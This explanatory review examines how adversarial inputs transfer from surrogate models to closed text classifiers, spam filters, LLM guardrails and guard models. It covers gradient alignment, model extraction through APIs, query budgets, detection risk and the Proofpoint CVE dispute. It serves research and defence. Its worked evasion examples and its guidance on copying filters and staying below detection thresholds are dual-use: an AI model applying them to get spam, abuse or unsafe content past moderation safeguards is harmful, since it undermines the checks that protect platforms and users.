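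In one test with neural networks, inputs were on average 1.64 units from the first network's decision boundary in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was within 0.32 units of the first's. The attacker could move an input by 5 units, far enough to cross both. Training the second network to resist adversarial inputs widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63 units, which was still too small to stop inputs that fooled the first network from fooling the second.

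Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions from an original input led to an error, because adversarial inputs that lay in only one narrow direction might fail to fool a slightly different model. For two simple networks trained on digits, an average of 44 directions fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, a design intended for images, the averages were 15 and 2. Both pairs had the same task and data, so the difference came from the choice of models.

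Some of the similarity comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s towards the average 7, and images of 7s towards the average 3, without consulting any model. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier, from 99 to 43 per cent for a simple neural network and from almost 100 to 76 per cent for a convolutional one. On the malware data, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features in this way cut accuracy from over 94 per cent to 65 per cent for a linear classifier and 72 per cent for a neural network. An attacker with a good sample of the data could have caused these errors without a surrogate.

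An input that fools one classifier may not fool another, even when both are easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues added a signal to two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, so that the two pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier cannot use this signal, since neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product. Without the signal, more than 60 per cent of adversarial inputs transferred between the two classifiers. With it, small changes still fooled each classifier, but the changes that worked on one did not work on the other. The example is artificial, but a text filter that only counts words and one that also uses their order might differ in a similar way.

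### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect should survive the move from surrogate to target. They start from the target's loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. For a small change δ to an input x,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g,

where g is the gradient of the target's loss at x. This is a linear approximation: it treats the loss as a flat slope near x.

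Suppose the attacker can move the input by a distance ε. With white-box access, the best choice is to move straight up the slope, along g, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. An attacker with only a surrogate knows the surrogate's gradient, ĝ, and moves along that instead. The target's loss then rises by ε‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Dividing the second result by the first gives

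effect relative to a white-box attack = cos θ = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖).

If the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the target's, the cosine is 1 and the attack has the same effect as one that uses the target's gradient. A cosine of 0.3 gives 30 per cent of that effect, and a cosine of zero gives none. The formula applies when the limit on the attacker's changes is a straight-line distance, and other limits lead to slightly different formulas.

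An attacker who achieves 30 per cent of the white-box effect has a success rate that depends on how far above the threshold messages start. Suppose a white-box attacker can lower any spam message's score by 3.0, and an attacker with a poorly aligned surrogate can lower it by 0.9. If every message starts less than 0.9 above the threshold, both attackers always succeed. If every message starts between 0.9 and 3.0 above it, the white-box attacker always succeeds and the other never does.

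The formula also separates two causes of transfer: the cosine, which depends on both models, and ‖g‖, which depends only on the target. When ‖g‖ is large, the target's loss rises steeply in some direction, so the target is easier to fool from any surrogate with a positive cosine. Demontis and colleagues call this the target's intrinsic vulnerability.

The experiments tested these ideas on images of 8s and 9s and on Android malware. In the digit experiments, the surrogate and target each had 5,900 training images, with none in common, and the attacker sent no queries. Each learning method had a more complex and a less complex version. Complexity here means how closely the model can fit its training data, and it was controlled mainly through regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameters. The less complex versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Across pairs of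 models, more of the white-box attack's effect survived when the cosine was higher.

Less complex models also made better surrogates on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. A complex model's loss has many small peaks and dips that depend on the particular training sample, so an attack can exploit a feature that no other model shares. A smoother model is more likely to reflect the general pattern in the data. Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained by the same method, so the finding does not mean a word-counting filter is a better surrogate than a large neural network.

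### Why the cosine is only a rough guide for text

Because text changes in whole words or characters, a small disagreement between two models about which word matters most can have a large effect.

The hypothetical spam filter from earlier gives "free" a weight of +1.2 and "prize" +2.0, with a threshold of 2.3. Suppose a surrogate has a threshold of 3.0 and the same weights except for "free", at +2.0, and "prize", at +1.9. The cosine between the two lists of weights is 0.97, so the formula predicts almost the full white-box effect. But an attacker who may delete one word from "Claim your free prize" would choose "free", because that lowers the surrogate's score most, from 4.7 to 2.7. On the target, deleting "free" lowers the score only from 4.0 to 2.8, which is 60 per cent of the largest reduction possible with one deletion, and the filter still blocks the message. Deleting "prize" would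 have lowered the score to 2.0 and got the message through.

For neural networks, the cosine between two models' gradients may be undefined. A neural text classifier turns each piece of text into a list of numbers learned in training, and its gradient is calculated with respect to those numbers. Two models may split the same sentence into different pieces and use lists of different lengths, in which case their gradients have no common set of directions and can't be compared directly.

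In the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the malware data is the closest to text, because each of its 5,000 features is either present or absent. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a program but could not remove any. The main findings from the digit data held here too, so attacks can still transfer when features cannot be changed gradually. However, a program can contain unused features without its user noticing, and a sentence has much less room for such additions.

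### Transfer between text classifiers in 2020

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, carried out the first systematic study of transfer between text classifiers. They trained 63 neural networks to judge whether film reviews were positive and to sort news items by topic. Most were types that were standard before 2018, namely convolutional networks (CNNs), which look at short runs of words, and LSTMs and two-way BiLSTMs, which read a text in sequence. The rest were models from the BERT family, which are trained first on very large collections of text and then adapted to a task.

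Yuan and colleagues used two existing attack methods that replace words with dictionary synonyms until a text fools one model. They then tried 500 successful texts per model on the other models. The table gives the average transfer rates for news topics under one of the two methods.

| Texts altered to fool | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 39% | 35% | 19% |
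| BiLSTM | 39% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| CNN | 34% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| BERT family | 36% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Within a family, 40 to 45 per cent of the altered texts transferred, but only 17 to 19 per cent transferred from the older networks to the BERT family. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the BERT models were harder to fool because of their training on large text collections and the way they split up words. They also found that these models spread their attention over more of a text, so changing a few words had less effect on the classification.

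Transfer in the opposite direction was about twice as common, with 35 to 36 per cent of the texts made for BERT models fooling the older networks. The older networks could be easier to fool, in which case an equally well-aligned attack would have more effect on them. Gradient alignment cannot explain the difference, because the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate.

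Yuan and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time and compared each result with the transfer between two copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. Tokenisation, the way a model divides text into words, fragments of words or characters, mattered most. Under the attack method used for the table, a different tokenisation lowered transfer on news topics by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for a different architecture, 9 for different word representations and 7 for a different number of layers. The second attack method gave the same order, but none of its differences on news exceeded 3 points.

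A further comparison shows how much of this transfer came from the data. Yuan and colleagues drew up one set of synonym replacements with the help of six of their models and another from word statistics in the training data alone, then applied both without querying the targets. On news topics, the first set fooled the 63 models 69 per cent of the time on average and the second 40 per cent. On film reviews, the figures were 88 and 79 per cent. Studying models added 29 percentage points on news topics but only 9 on film reviews, where the attacker could get most of the needed information from word statistics. Both sets could change up to 30 per cent of the words in a text, which is a generous limit for an attacker who needs to preserve the meaning.

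These tasks are also easier to attack than a filter because more than one wrong label counts as a success. An attack on a news item about sport succeeds if the target files the item under business, science or world news. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey that draws on experiments with images, reports that inputs meant to cause any error transfer much better than inputs meant to cause a particular one. A spam filter has only one wrong answer for a spam message, so the distinction disappears, but someone trying to get a post into one particular category of a larger system would do worse than the news figures suggest.

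### Results from 2025 and 2026

Classifiers and attacks have both changed since 2020. Many classifiers are now large language models that sort texts by following a written instruction, with no training for the specific task. Attackers can now use language models to rewrite a whole message instead of swapping single words.

Synonym-replacement attacks have also improved. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) altered reviews and news items using four surrogate models at once, then tested the altered texts on other models. Against a BERT classifier, two earlier transfer methods succeeded on 13 to 43 per cent of texts, while the new method succeeded on 59 per cent of news items and 70 to 99 per cent of reviews. Against three language models released in 2024 or earlier, the earlier methods succeeded on 9 to 22 per cent of texts and the new one on 32 to 73 per cent. The new method also fooled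 two commercial sentiment services on 64 and 75 per cent of 100 sampled reviews. These results suggest that the BERT family resisted attacks in 2020 partly because the attacks of the time were weak.

These rates are not directly comparable with those of 2020, because Liu and colleagues count a text as a success if any of up to ten altered versions fools the target. If each version had a 10 per cent chance and the chances were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 65 per cent of the time. Real versions of one text resemble each other, so their chances are not independent, but the calculation illustrates how much allowing ten attempts can raise the rate. A spammer may be able to make ten attempts without penalty, but could lose the account on a platform that suspends users after a few blocked posts.

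*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on spam, hateful and toxic comments, and fake news. A language model kept rewriting each text to try to make the same model, acting as the classifier, get it wrong. Between 68 and 100 per cent of the successful rewrites also fooled a separate classifier. On one set of spam messages, 52 per cent of the originals led to a successful rewrite and 86 per cent of those rewrites fooled the second classifier, so about 44 per cent of the originals produced a text that fooled both models. An earlier method based on small edits fooled the same language models at most about 1 per cent of the time.

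The first stage in this study used a language model as a stand-in to practise on. It relied only on the model's written replies, so an attacker would not have needed access to its internals. High transfer from such a model is evidence that practice on another classifier helps, but not that the attacker needs white-box access to it.

Some of the transfer also has a less worrying explanation. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewritten comments were less aggressive than the originals, and that spam rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. If a rewrite removes the abuse from an abusive comment, a second classifier that accepts it has made no mistake. Such rewrites transfer very well because accurate classifiers agree about them. The rewrites passed an automatic similarity check, but the language model that performed it sometimes gave high scores to texts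 that had lost much of their content.

There is less evidence on misinformation. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, between 72 and 100 per cent of the successful fake-news rewrites also fooled other classifiers, but the classifiers judged short political statements. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which studies detectors that check claims against retrieved evidence, leaves transfer between detection systems to future work. Whether two such detectors fail on the same inputs could depend on whether they retrieve the same documents, so their transfer rate cannot be inferred from tests on ordinary classifiers.

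Transfer can also look low for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested one guard model, a language model trained to flag unsafe content, on inputs made to fool four BERT-type toxicity classifiers. On a collection of rude and offensive comments, only 1.8 to 3.1 per cent transferred. But the guard model's categories did not cover ordinary rudeness, and it flagged only about 6.5 per cent of the original toxic comments. The study counted a transfer only when the guard model had classified the original comment correctly, so few toxic comments could count. The rest already passed unaltered, so an attacker would not have needed transfer for them.

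On a second dataset, of hate speech against demographic groups, 8 to 15 per cent of all inputs transferred, compared with 31 to 42 per cent of the toxic texts alone. The higher rate is the relevant one for someone trying to get abuse past a filter, because the overall rate includes harmless texts altered to look toxic.

### Altered images that fooled only one guard model

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues found almost no transfer between four guard models that read an image together with a text. They altered harmless images, in ways a person would not easily notice, so that a guard model would reject a user's legitimate request as unsafe. With white-box access, they succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time on the model they attacked. The same images fooled the other three models only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time.

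Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders, which turn pixels into the numbers the rest of the model uses. Their attack adjusts an image until one encoder's numbers resemble those for unsafe images. Another encoder computes different numbers from the same pixels, so the small changes may not have the same effect on it. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory, since unrelated encoders could easily have nearly perpendicular gradients. A direct test would compare transfer between guard models that share an encoder with transfer between ones that do not.

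Shi and colleagues did not design their attack to transfer. They imagine a company that wants to disrupt a competitor's service without affecting its own guard model, so they regard low transfer as an advantage. Transfer can be much higher when researchers try for it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on text, with the same news items and the same BERT target, the rate rose from 13 per cent with the weakest method to 59 per cent with the strongest. The four guard models may share weaknesses that Shi and colleagues did not look for.

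The result may also not carry over to text because the changes are different. A faint pattern of pixels can affect one encoder and barely affect another, whereas every classifier given a sentence picks up a replaced word and has learned something about what it means. Tokenisation is the nearest equivalent of an image encoder in a text classifier, and Yuan and colleagues found in 2020 that it affected transfer more than any other design choice they tested. Even so, 17 to 19 per cent of altered texts transferred from the older networks to the BERT family, several times the highest rate between the guard models.

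Another difference is that Shi and colleagues made safe content look unsafe, while a spammer wants the reverse. A guard model may flag an image for any of many signs of danger, and different models may respond to different signs. To make an unsafe text pass, the attacker has to remove or disguise whatever the target flags, and two filters trained to catch the same thing will often flag the same words. This is a reason to expect more transfer when the attacker wants unsafe text to pass, though none of these experiments tests it.

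### What a rate for one pair says about another

A high transfer rate proves that two models share errors an attacker can find by studying one of them, so a filter's owner can't assume that hiding the parameters keeps attackers out. A low rate proves less, because the attack may have been weak or aimed at one model's peculiarities, or the target may have already missed most of the original inputs.

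Neither kind of result extends easily to a new pair of classifiers. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) used one surrogate built from decision trees to attack several detectors of malicious network traffic. On most datasets, between 1 and 6 per cent of attempts fooled a neural network. In one comparison, the average success rate was 31 per cent against language models and 44 per cent against another model built from decision trees. Someone who had tested only the neural network would have concluded that the surrogate was nearly useless. The inputs were network traffic measurements rather than prose, but success rates vary similarly among text classifiers.

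Transfer rates vary widely even when the model stays the same. *FlipJev* (2026) tested a language model that performed any of nine classification tasks, depending on the question it received, and measured whether an alteration found for one task also worked on another. The transfer rate averaged 18 per cent over 72 pairs of tasks, but it was at least 50 per cent in 11 pairs and below 20 per cent in 51. An alteration found on long scientific papers changed the verdict on 90 to 100 per cent of texts in five of the other collections. Transfer between tasks within one model is new, because older classifiers were separate models for separate tasks.

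Larger samples would not remove the problem. With 500 texts, a measured rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, far less than the differences between pairs in Yuan and colleagues' table. The uncertainty comes from not knowing which pair the closed target belongs to. An outsider usually cannot tell how the target splits up text, what data it was trained on or how steep its gradients are, and these factors affected the rates most. But the filter's owner can run inputs made for several published models on the filter itself.

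Even a transfer rate measured on the right pair of classifiers doesn't show how much the surrogate helps an attacker unless it is compared with the success rate of an equally skilled attacker without a surrogate.

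## Experiments that compare attackers with and without a model to study

In a fair test of what a surrogate adds, two attackers have the same target, inputs and query budget, but only one has a surrogate. Few published experiments come close to this, and the closest used images.

If an attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers, the query count in such a test should include the training queries, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a spammer sends a filter 800 messages, trains a surrogate on the verdicts, and then needs one attempt for each message in the campaign. A campaign of one message takes 801 queries. A campaign of 10,000 messages takes 10,800, or 1.08 per message. Whether the surrogate was worth building therefore depends on how many messages the spammer wants to send.

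A surrogate could get more of the attacker's inputs past the classifier, reduce the number of queries needed for each success, or make the attacker less likely to get caught. It need not do all three. Researchers have measured success rates and query counts, but the experiments below did not measure the risk of getting caught.

### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a researcher gives each attacker 100 separate spam messages. The attacker without a surrogate gets 40 past the filter, and the attacker with one gets 48. The difference is 8 percentage points, but another 200 messages could have given a different answer. For two success rates p₀ and p₁, each measured on n messages, the usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is

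(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

Here the square root is about 0.07, so the interval runs from about −6 to 22 points, and the surrogate could help a lot or not help. With 1,000 messages per attacker and the same two rates, the interval runs from about 4 to 12 points, which excludes zero.

Giving both attackers the same 100 messages can also narrow the interval. Suppose both succeed on 38 messages, only the attacker with the surrogate succeeds on another 10, and only the attacker without it on another 2. The totals are still 48 and 40, but the interval is now about 1 to 15 points, because messages that are easy or hard for both attackers no longer add noise. Readers can't calculate this interval if a paper reports only the totals.

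### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker could build a useful surrogate model from a target's labels alone. They started with about 100 images of handwritten digits, sent these and artificial variations of them to the target, and trained the surrogate on the labels it returned. They then altered 10,000 other images to fool the surrogate and tried them on the target.

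Their targets were classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The MetaMind classifier misclassified up to 84 per cent of the altered images. The other two misclassified between 84 and 96 per cent when the surrogate had learned from 800 answers, and between 92 and 97 per cent when it had learned from 6,400, which is still less than one query for each altered image.

Even inaccurate surrogates could be useful to attackers. One trained on the MetaMind classifier's outputs identified only 67 per cent of ordinary digits correctly, but the classifier misclassified up to 79 per cent of the images altered using that surrogate.

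Papernot and colleagues had uploaded the training images for these classifiers themselves and let each company's service do the training, so the targets were not finished commercial products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out this difference, since its own target was a Google image service that the company had trained on large amounts of its own data. It also cites an earlier attack on another commercial image service, in which researchers used several open models as surrogates to make images meant to get a particular wrong label. Only 18 per cent of those images transferred.

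Papernot and colleagues did not test an attacker who spent the same 800 or 6,400 queries without building a surrogate. Their results therefore show that an attacker can succeed without white-box access to the target, but not how much the surrogate contributed. Nor do they show that publishing a model helps attackers, since the surrogate came from the target's own answers. (The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes these queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues used only labels and discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned.)

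In one of their tests, a surrogate was more useful to the attacker than the target's own parameters. The target was a digit classifier they had trained to resist small changes. An attack that used its parameters succeeded on 10 per cent of images, while the same attack on a surrogate produced images that fooled the target 39 per cent of the time. An attacker with the parameters could also have built the surrogate, so the 10 per cent result reflects a poor choice of attack.

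### Copying text classifiers

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried to copy text classifiers through their interfaces. They sent 67,349 pieces of unrelated text to a classifier that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, at an estimated cost of $62, and trained a copy on the answers. The copy agreed with the target on 94.9 per cent of test sentences. When the target returned only labels, without scores, agreement was 94.2 per cent, so hiding the scores gave almost no protection against copying.

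With a tenth as many queries, the copy's accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 89.6 per cent. One reason copying took so few queries is that both the target and the copy started from the public version of BERT, which had already learned a great deal about language. The attacker therefore benefited from an open model, even though nobody had published the target's parameters.

Krishna and colleagues measured copying but did not test evasion. Two classifiers can agree on nearly every ordinary sentence and still make different mistakes on altered ones. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used copies to attack the originals. They copied classifiers of reviews, news items and blog posts, at estimated costs of $7 to $520 at Google's prices. Between 36 and 65 per cent of the texts altered to fool a copy also fooled the original.

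Their results confirm that an accurate copy is not always a good surrogate. They used the same kind of BERT model to copy six news classifiers, each built on a different language model. The copies were all 89 to 90 per cent accurate, but the share of altered texts that fooled the target ranged from 28 to 48 per cent. The share was highest when the copy and the target were the same kind of model. Hiding the scores lowered the copies' accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but it lowered the share of texts that fooled the target by 8 to 15 points.

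He and colleagues compared their attack with three others that they call black-box, and theirs succeeded more than twice as often in the best case. But they describe all these success rates as transfer from the copy to the target, so the other attackers apparently had the copy too. If so, the comparison shows which attack uses a copy better, but it doesn't include an attacker without one.

*GradEscape* (2025), which attacks detectors of AI-written text, has a similar gap. A surrogate trained on 2,000 of a detector's outputs achieved an evasion rate close to that of a white-box attack. A surrogate trained on data similar to the detector's training data also came close, and required no queries. An attacker who could build either surrogate would have gained little from the detector's parameters. The study does not show how well an attacker could have done with 2,000 queries and no surrogate.

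### The cleanest comparison

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested the value of a surrogate almost directly. They took existing attacks that search for an adversarial image by querying the target, and ran each one twice on the same images with the same query limit. One run started from the original images, and the other started from versions already altered to fool several local models. If an altered version fooled the target immediately, the attack on that image took only one query.

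The table gives the results for one of their two search methods. Hardened targets are models trained to resist adversarial inputs.

| Target | Success without surrogates | Success with surrogates | Queries per success without | Queries per success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91% | 99% | 1,610 | 282 |
| Small photographs | 93% | 98% | 1,203 | 276 |
| Large photographs | 95% | 98% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
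| Digits, hardened | 7.5% | 7.5% | 50,102 | 49,776 |
| Small photographs, hardened | 64% | 65% | 2,632 | 2,532 |

Against ordinary targets, the surrogates cut the number of queries by between a third and five sixths. They raised success rates much less, because the attacker without surrogates already succeeded more than nine times in ten. The other search method succeeded less often on digits without surrogates, and there they raised its success rate from 78 to 89 per cent. Against hardened targets, the surrogates made almost no difference in most tests.

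Part of the saving came from images that transferred immediately, as 63 per cent of the digits did. Images that failed to transfer also helped reduce queries. Only about 3 per cent of the large photographs fooled the target at once, but the surrogates still cut the number of queries by a third. A low transfer rate can therefore understate a surrogate's value to an attacker who can keep sending queries.

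The hypothetical spam filter from earlier shows how this could work for text. A misleading surrogate led the attacker to delete "free" from "Claim your free prize", but the message still scored 2.8, above the threshold of 2.3, and was blocked. Deleting "claim" as well lowers the score to 2.0, which gets the message through. The failed attempt therefore brought the attacker closer to success. But it also used up a change, since deleting "prize" alone would have been enough, and a text can take only so many changes before it loses its meaning.

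The saving depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against the hardened photograph classifier, it was about 4 per cent with ordinary surrogates and 21 per cent with hardened ones, but the hardened surrogates worked less well against the ordinary target. Suya and colleagues found no combination of their five local models that transferred well to both targets. An attacker who doesn't know how the defender trained the target would have to guess, or use queries to find out.

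Suya and colleagues also tried retraining the surrogates on the target's outputs during the attack. This reduced the number of queries per success from 282 to 194 for digits, but increased it from 276 to 459 for small photographs. They suspect that the images from the attack were too similar to train a good model of the harder task of classifying photographs.

An attacker can also use local models to choose which inputs to try first. Suya and colleagues considered an attacker who has 1,000 images and needs only 10 of them to fool the hardened photograph classifier. Trying the images in random order took about 101 queries, while starting with those that had most easily fooled the local models took about 20. Once the easy cases had run out, the target's scores were a better guide than the local models. Finding 10 more successes took about 26,300 queries in random order, 3,500 using the local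 models and 1,200 using the target's scores. A spammer with many versions of an advertisement also has to choose which to try first, though most filters do not return scores.

The attackers in these experiments saw the target's full scores. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a similar reduction in queries on images when the attacker sees only labels. A starting point made with a surrogate reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half the images needed no more than 12 queries, so a minority of difficult images accounted for most of those that remained. An attacker who could give up on the difficult images would get a far larger reduction than the one in the averages.

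### Tests on ordinary text classifiers

The closest test on text comes from Liu and colleagues, whose synonym-replacement attack uses four surrogates at once. They compared it with two earlier surrogate attacks and six attacks that only query the target, running all nine on the same targets and the same 500 texts from each collection. The table gives success rates against a BERT classifier.

| Texts | Best of six attacks without a surrogate, 100 queries | Two earlier surrogate attacks, 10 queries | New surrogate attack, 10 queries |
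|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 63% | 19% and 38% | 70% |
| News items | 41% | 13% and 22% | 59% |
| Business reviews | 46% | 28% and 43% | 93% |
| Long film reviews | 45% | 37% and 26% | 99% |

On every collection, the best attack without a surrogate beat both earlier surrogate attacks but lost to the new one. Someone who knew only the earlier attacks might have concluded that surrogates were not worth using. The new attack's results are more impressive because it used a tenth as many queries as the best attack without a surrogate. The difference in query budgets also makes the earlier attacks' losses hard to interpret, because they might have won with 100 queries.

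The attacks also differ in how they choose words and what changes they make, so the surrogates may not explain all of the new attack's lead. A cleaner test would run Liu and colleagues' search on the target's own scores, with the same number of queries and no surrogates. The search queries its models many times for each text, so it might find very little in 10 queries, or even 100. The drop in its success would then measure what the surrogates contribute.

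Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two commercial sentiment services, using 100 reviews. On one service, the new attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time and the best attack without a surrogate 60 per cent, a difference of about four reviews. If the two attacks had been tested on separate samples, the interval for that difference would have run from about −9 to 18 points. On the other service, the rates were 75 and 37 per cent, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The two earlier surrogate attacks succeeded only 10 to 19 per cent of the time across both services.

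Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, trained a surrogate on a much smaller set of 50 texts labelled by the target. They then used the surrogate to alter texts that expressed emotions or opinions. Against two commercial language models acting as classifiers, a single attempt per text succeeded 41 to 46 per cent of the time on average. That was better than query-only attacks limited to fewer than 30 queries per text, but worse than query-only attacks with no limit. With five attempts per text, the success rate rose to 69 per cent, which was also higher than that of the unlimited attacks.

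The query counts leave out the 50 training texts. In the tests on smaller classifiers, query-only attacks with access to just the labels used an average of about 9 to 23 queries per text. If such an attack uses 10 queries per text, and an attack with a surrogate uses 50 for training and 5 per text, both use 100 queries for 10 texts. The surrogate attack uses 55 queries instead of 10 for a single text, but 5,050 instead of 10,000 for 1,000 texts. It also succeeded more often in these tests.

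Wang and colleagues also replaced their trained surrogate with ready-made models that resembled the targets. This lowered two measures of the attack's success by an average of 23 and 26 per cent. So 50 of the target's answers helped this attacker more than access to a similar model did. The attack was designed around a trained surrogate, which may have put the ready-made models at a disadvantage. The preprint also has a placeholder where one of its main results should be, so its figures need some caution.

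*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) directly tested whether information from an open detector helps attackers get past a closed commercial guardrail. The information raised attack success overall, although the gain varied and one comparison showed none.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) examines an attacker who cannot query the target. This attacker trains a surrogate on data different from the target's and gets one attempt per text, while the attackers it is compared with may query the target. If the surrogate attack did better under those conditions, the surrogate would clearly be valuable, but a worse result would show little because the other attackers had more information. The paper lacks a comparison with an attacker who also gets one attempt but has no surrogate and must rely on general knowledge of which words matter.

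### Attacks without a surrogate are improving too

The value of a surrogate depends on how well an attacker could do without one, and that keeps changing. *PivotAttack* (2026) argues that earlier label-only attacks waste queries by starting with a heavily altered text and working back towards the original. It starts from the original and looks for the groups of words that keep the classifier's verdict from changing. *LBA* (2026), also a label-only attack, is designed for small query budgets and outperformed existing ones on six language models and four datasets. Neither was among the six query-only attacks in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The four surrogates might have a smaller advantage over these newer attacks.

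Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box attacks use fewer than 1,000 queries. They cite one work for this figure, on a search method for targets that return only labels, and do not say what kind of data it used. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, however, reports that a label-only attack on images usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The text attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests used a few dozen queries at most, but they often failed.

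### The risk of getting caught

An attacker with a ready-made surrogate can make most of the failed attempts in private, so the target's owner sees only the last few. This could be the largest advantage of a surrogate for someone who would lose an account after a few blocked messages, but these experiments do not measure it. Suya and colleagues mention detection as a reason to use fewer queries, citing evidence that defenders can recognise an attack from a series of queries, but they did not test their own attacks against such a defence.

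If each blocked attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of drawing attention, an attacker who makes 10 blocked attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of drawing attention, and one who makes 100 has about a 63 per cent chance. The difference between Liu and colleagues' two query budgets would then matter a great deal, even if both attacks had the same success rate.

Some real queries are more suspicious than others. Fifty unrelated reviews sent to train a surrogate might look like normal use, while 50 slightly different copies of one blocked advertisement would stand out. Thousands of training queries could attract attention by their number alone, though Papernot and colleagues point out that several users working together could split them. The number of queries is therefore a rough estimate of an attacker's risk of detection. A direct test would have both attackers target a filter whose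 owner is looking for attacks, and record how often each succeeds before the owner blocks the account.

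## Reports from deployed filters and organised safeguard tests

In an experiment, researchers choose the target and usually know how it works, but a deployed filter can have several parts, and its owner may change them during an attack. Evidence about deployed filters comes from vulnerability reports, companies' records of what their detectors missed, and tests in which a developer pays people to attack its own system.

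### The Proofpoint dispute

In March 2020, the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, published *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry about a spam filter made by the email security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote scores into email headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. According to the entry, anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the scoring model, and what they learned from it would help them write emails that "receive preferable scores". The entry mentions delivering malicious emails only as a goal.

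Later accounts claim more. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the researchers' emails as "going undetected by the system", and Vassilev and colleagues also write that the researchers evaded Proofpoint's product. Neither gives the number of emails sent or the share that arrived.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how useful such a copy would be. The score in the headers was an interim value from one engine, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of its customers also ran a second engine, whose model changed in real time and differed for each recipient.

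An interim score can still help an attacker. Suppose the invented spam filter from earlier wrote the sum of its word weights into the email headers, then added a penalty for unknown senders before reaching a verdict. A spammer who had copied the weights would know that "prize" adds more to the score of "Claim your free prize" than any other word, but not whether removing it would get the message past the filter. Proofpoint did not say whether its interim score affected the verdict indirectly.

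Frequent rule changes also do not necessarily make a copy obsolete. A new rule that blocks one spam campaign may leave the weights of ordinary words unchanged, and Proofpoint did not say how fast the scores themselves changed.

The second engine is a better reason to doubt that the copy was very useful. Suppose a copy helps a spammer get 60 per cent of messages past the first engine, and the second engine stops 90 per cent of all spam. If the two engines make unrelated mistakes, 6 per cent of the messages arrive. More would arrive if the engines tended to miss the same messages. A customer without the second engine would receive 60 per cent.

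Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same figure, along with a medium rating of 4.3 on an older version of the scale. These ratings do not settle the dispute, because Proofpoint's assumes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. It therefore covers the leaked information but not the spam that arrives because of the leak. Proofpoint's rating also treats the flaw as confirmed and working exploit code as available, so the company was not denying that the scores had leaked.

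Proofpoint recommended a setting that keeps the scores from going back to outside senders. Customers could also stop adding scores to emails, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. Hiding scores may not prevent copying, since Krishna and colleagues copied text classifiers almost as well from labels alone as from scores.

The outsiders built the copy from the target's own outputs, so they did not need a published model. They could also have tested wordings against the scores directly. None of these accounts compares the two approaches, so they don't show how much the copy helped.

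### Phishing pages that a detector found uncertain

The people who copied Proofpoint's model were researchers, and criminals may work differently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial inputs. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords or money. The detector examines images of web pages, so the results may not apply to text.

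According to Vassilev and colleagues, the detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the study identified 100 of them as adversarial. The attackers had used simple image edits, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research. An attacker could make such edits without knowing the detector's parameters.

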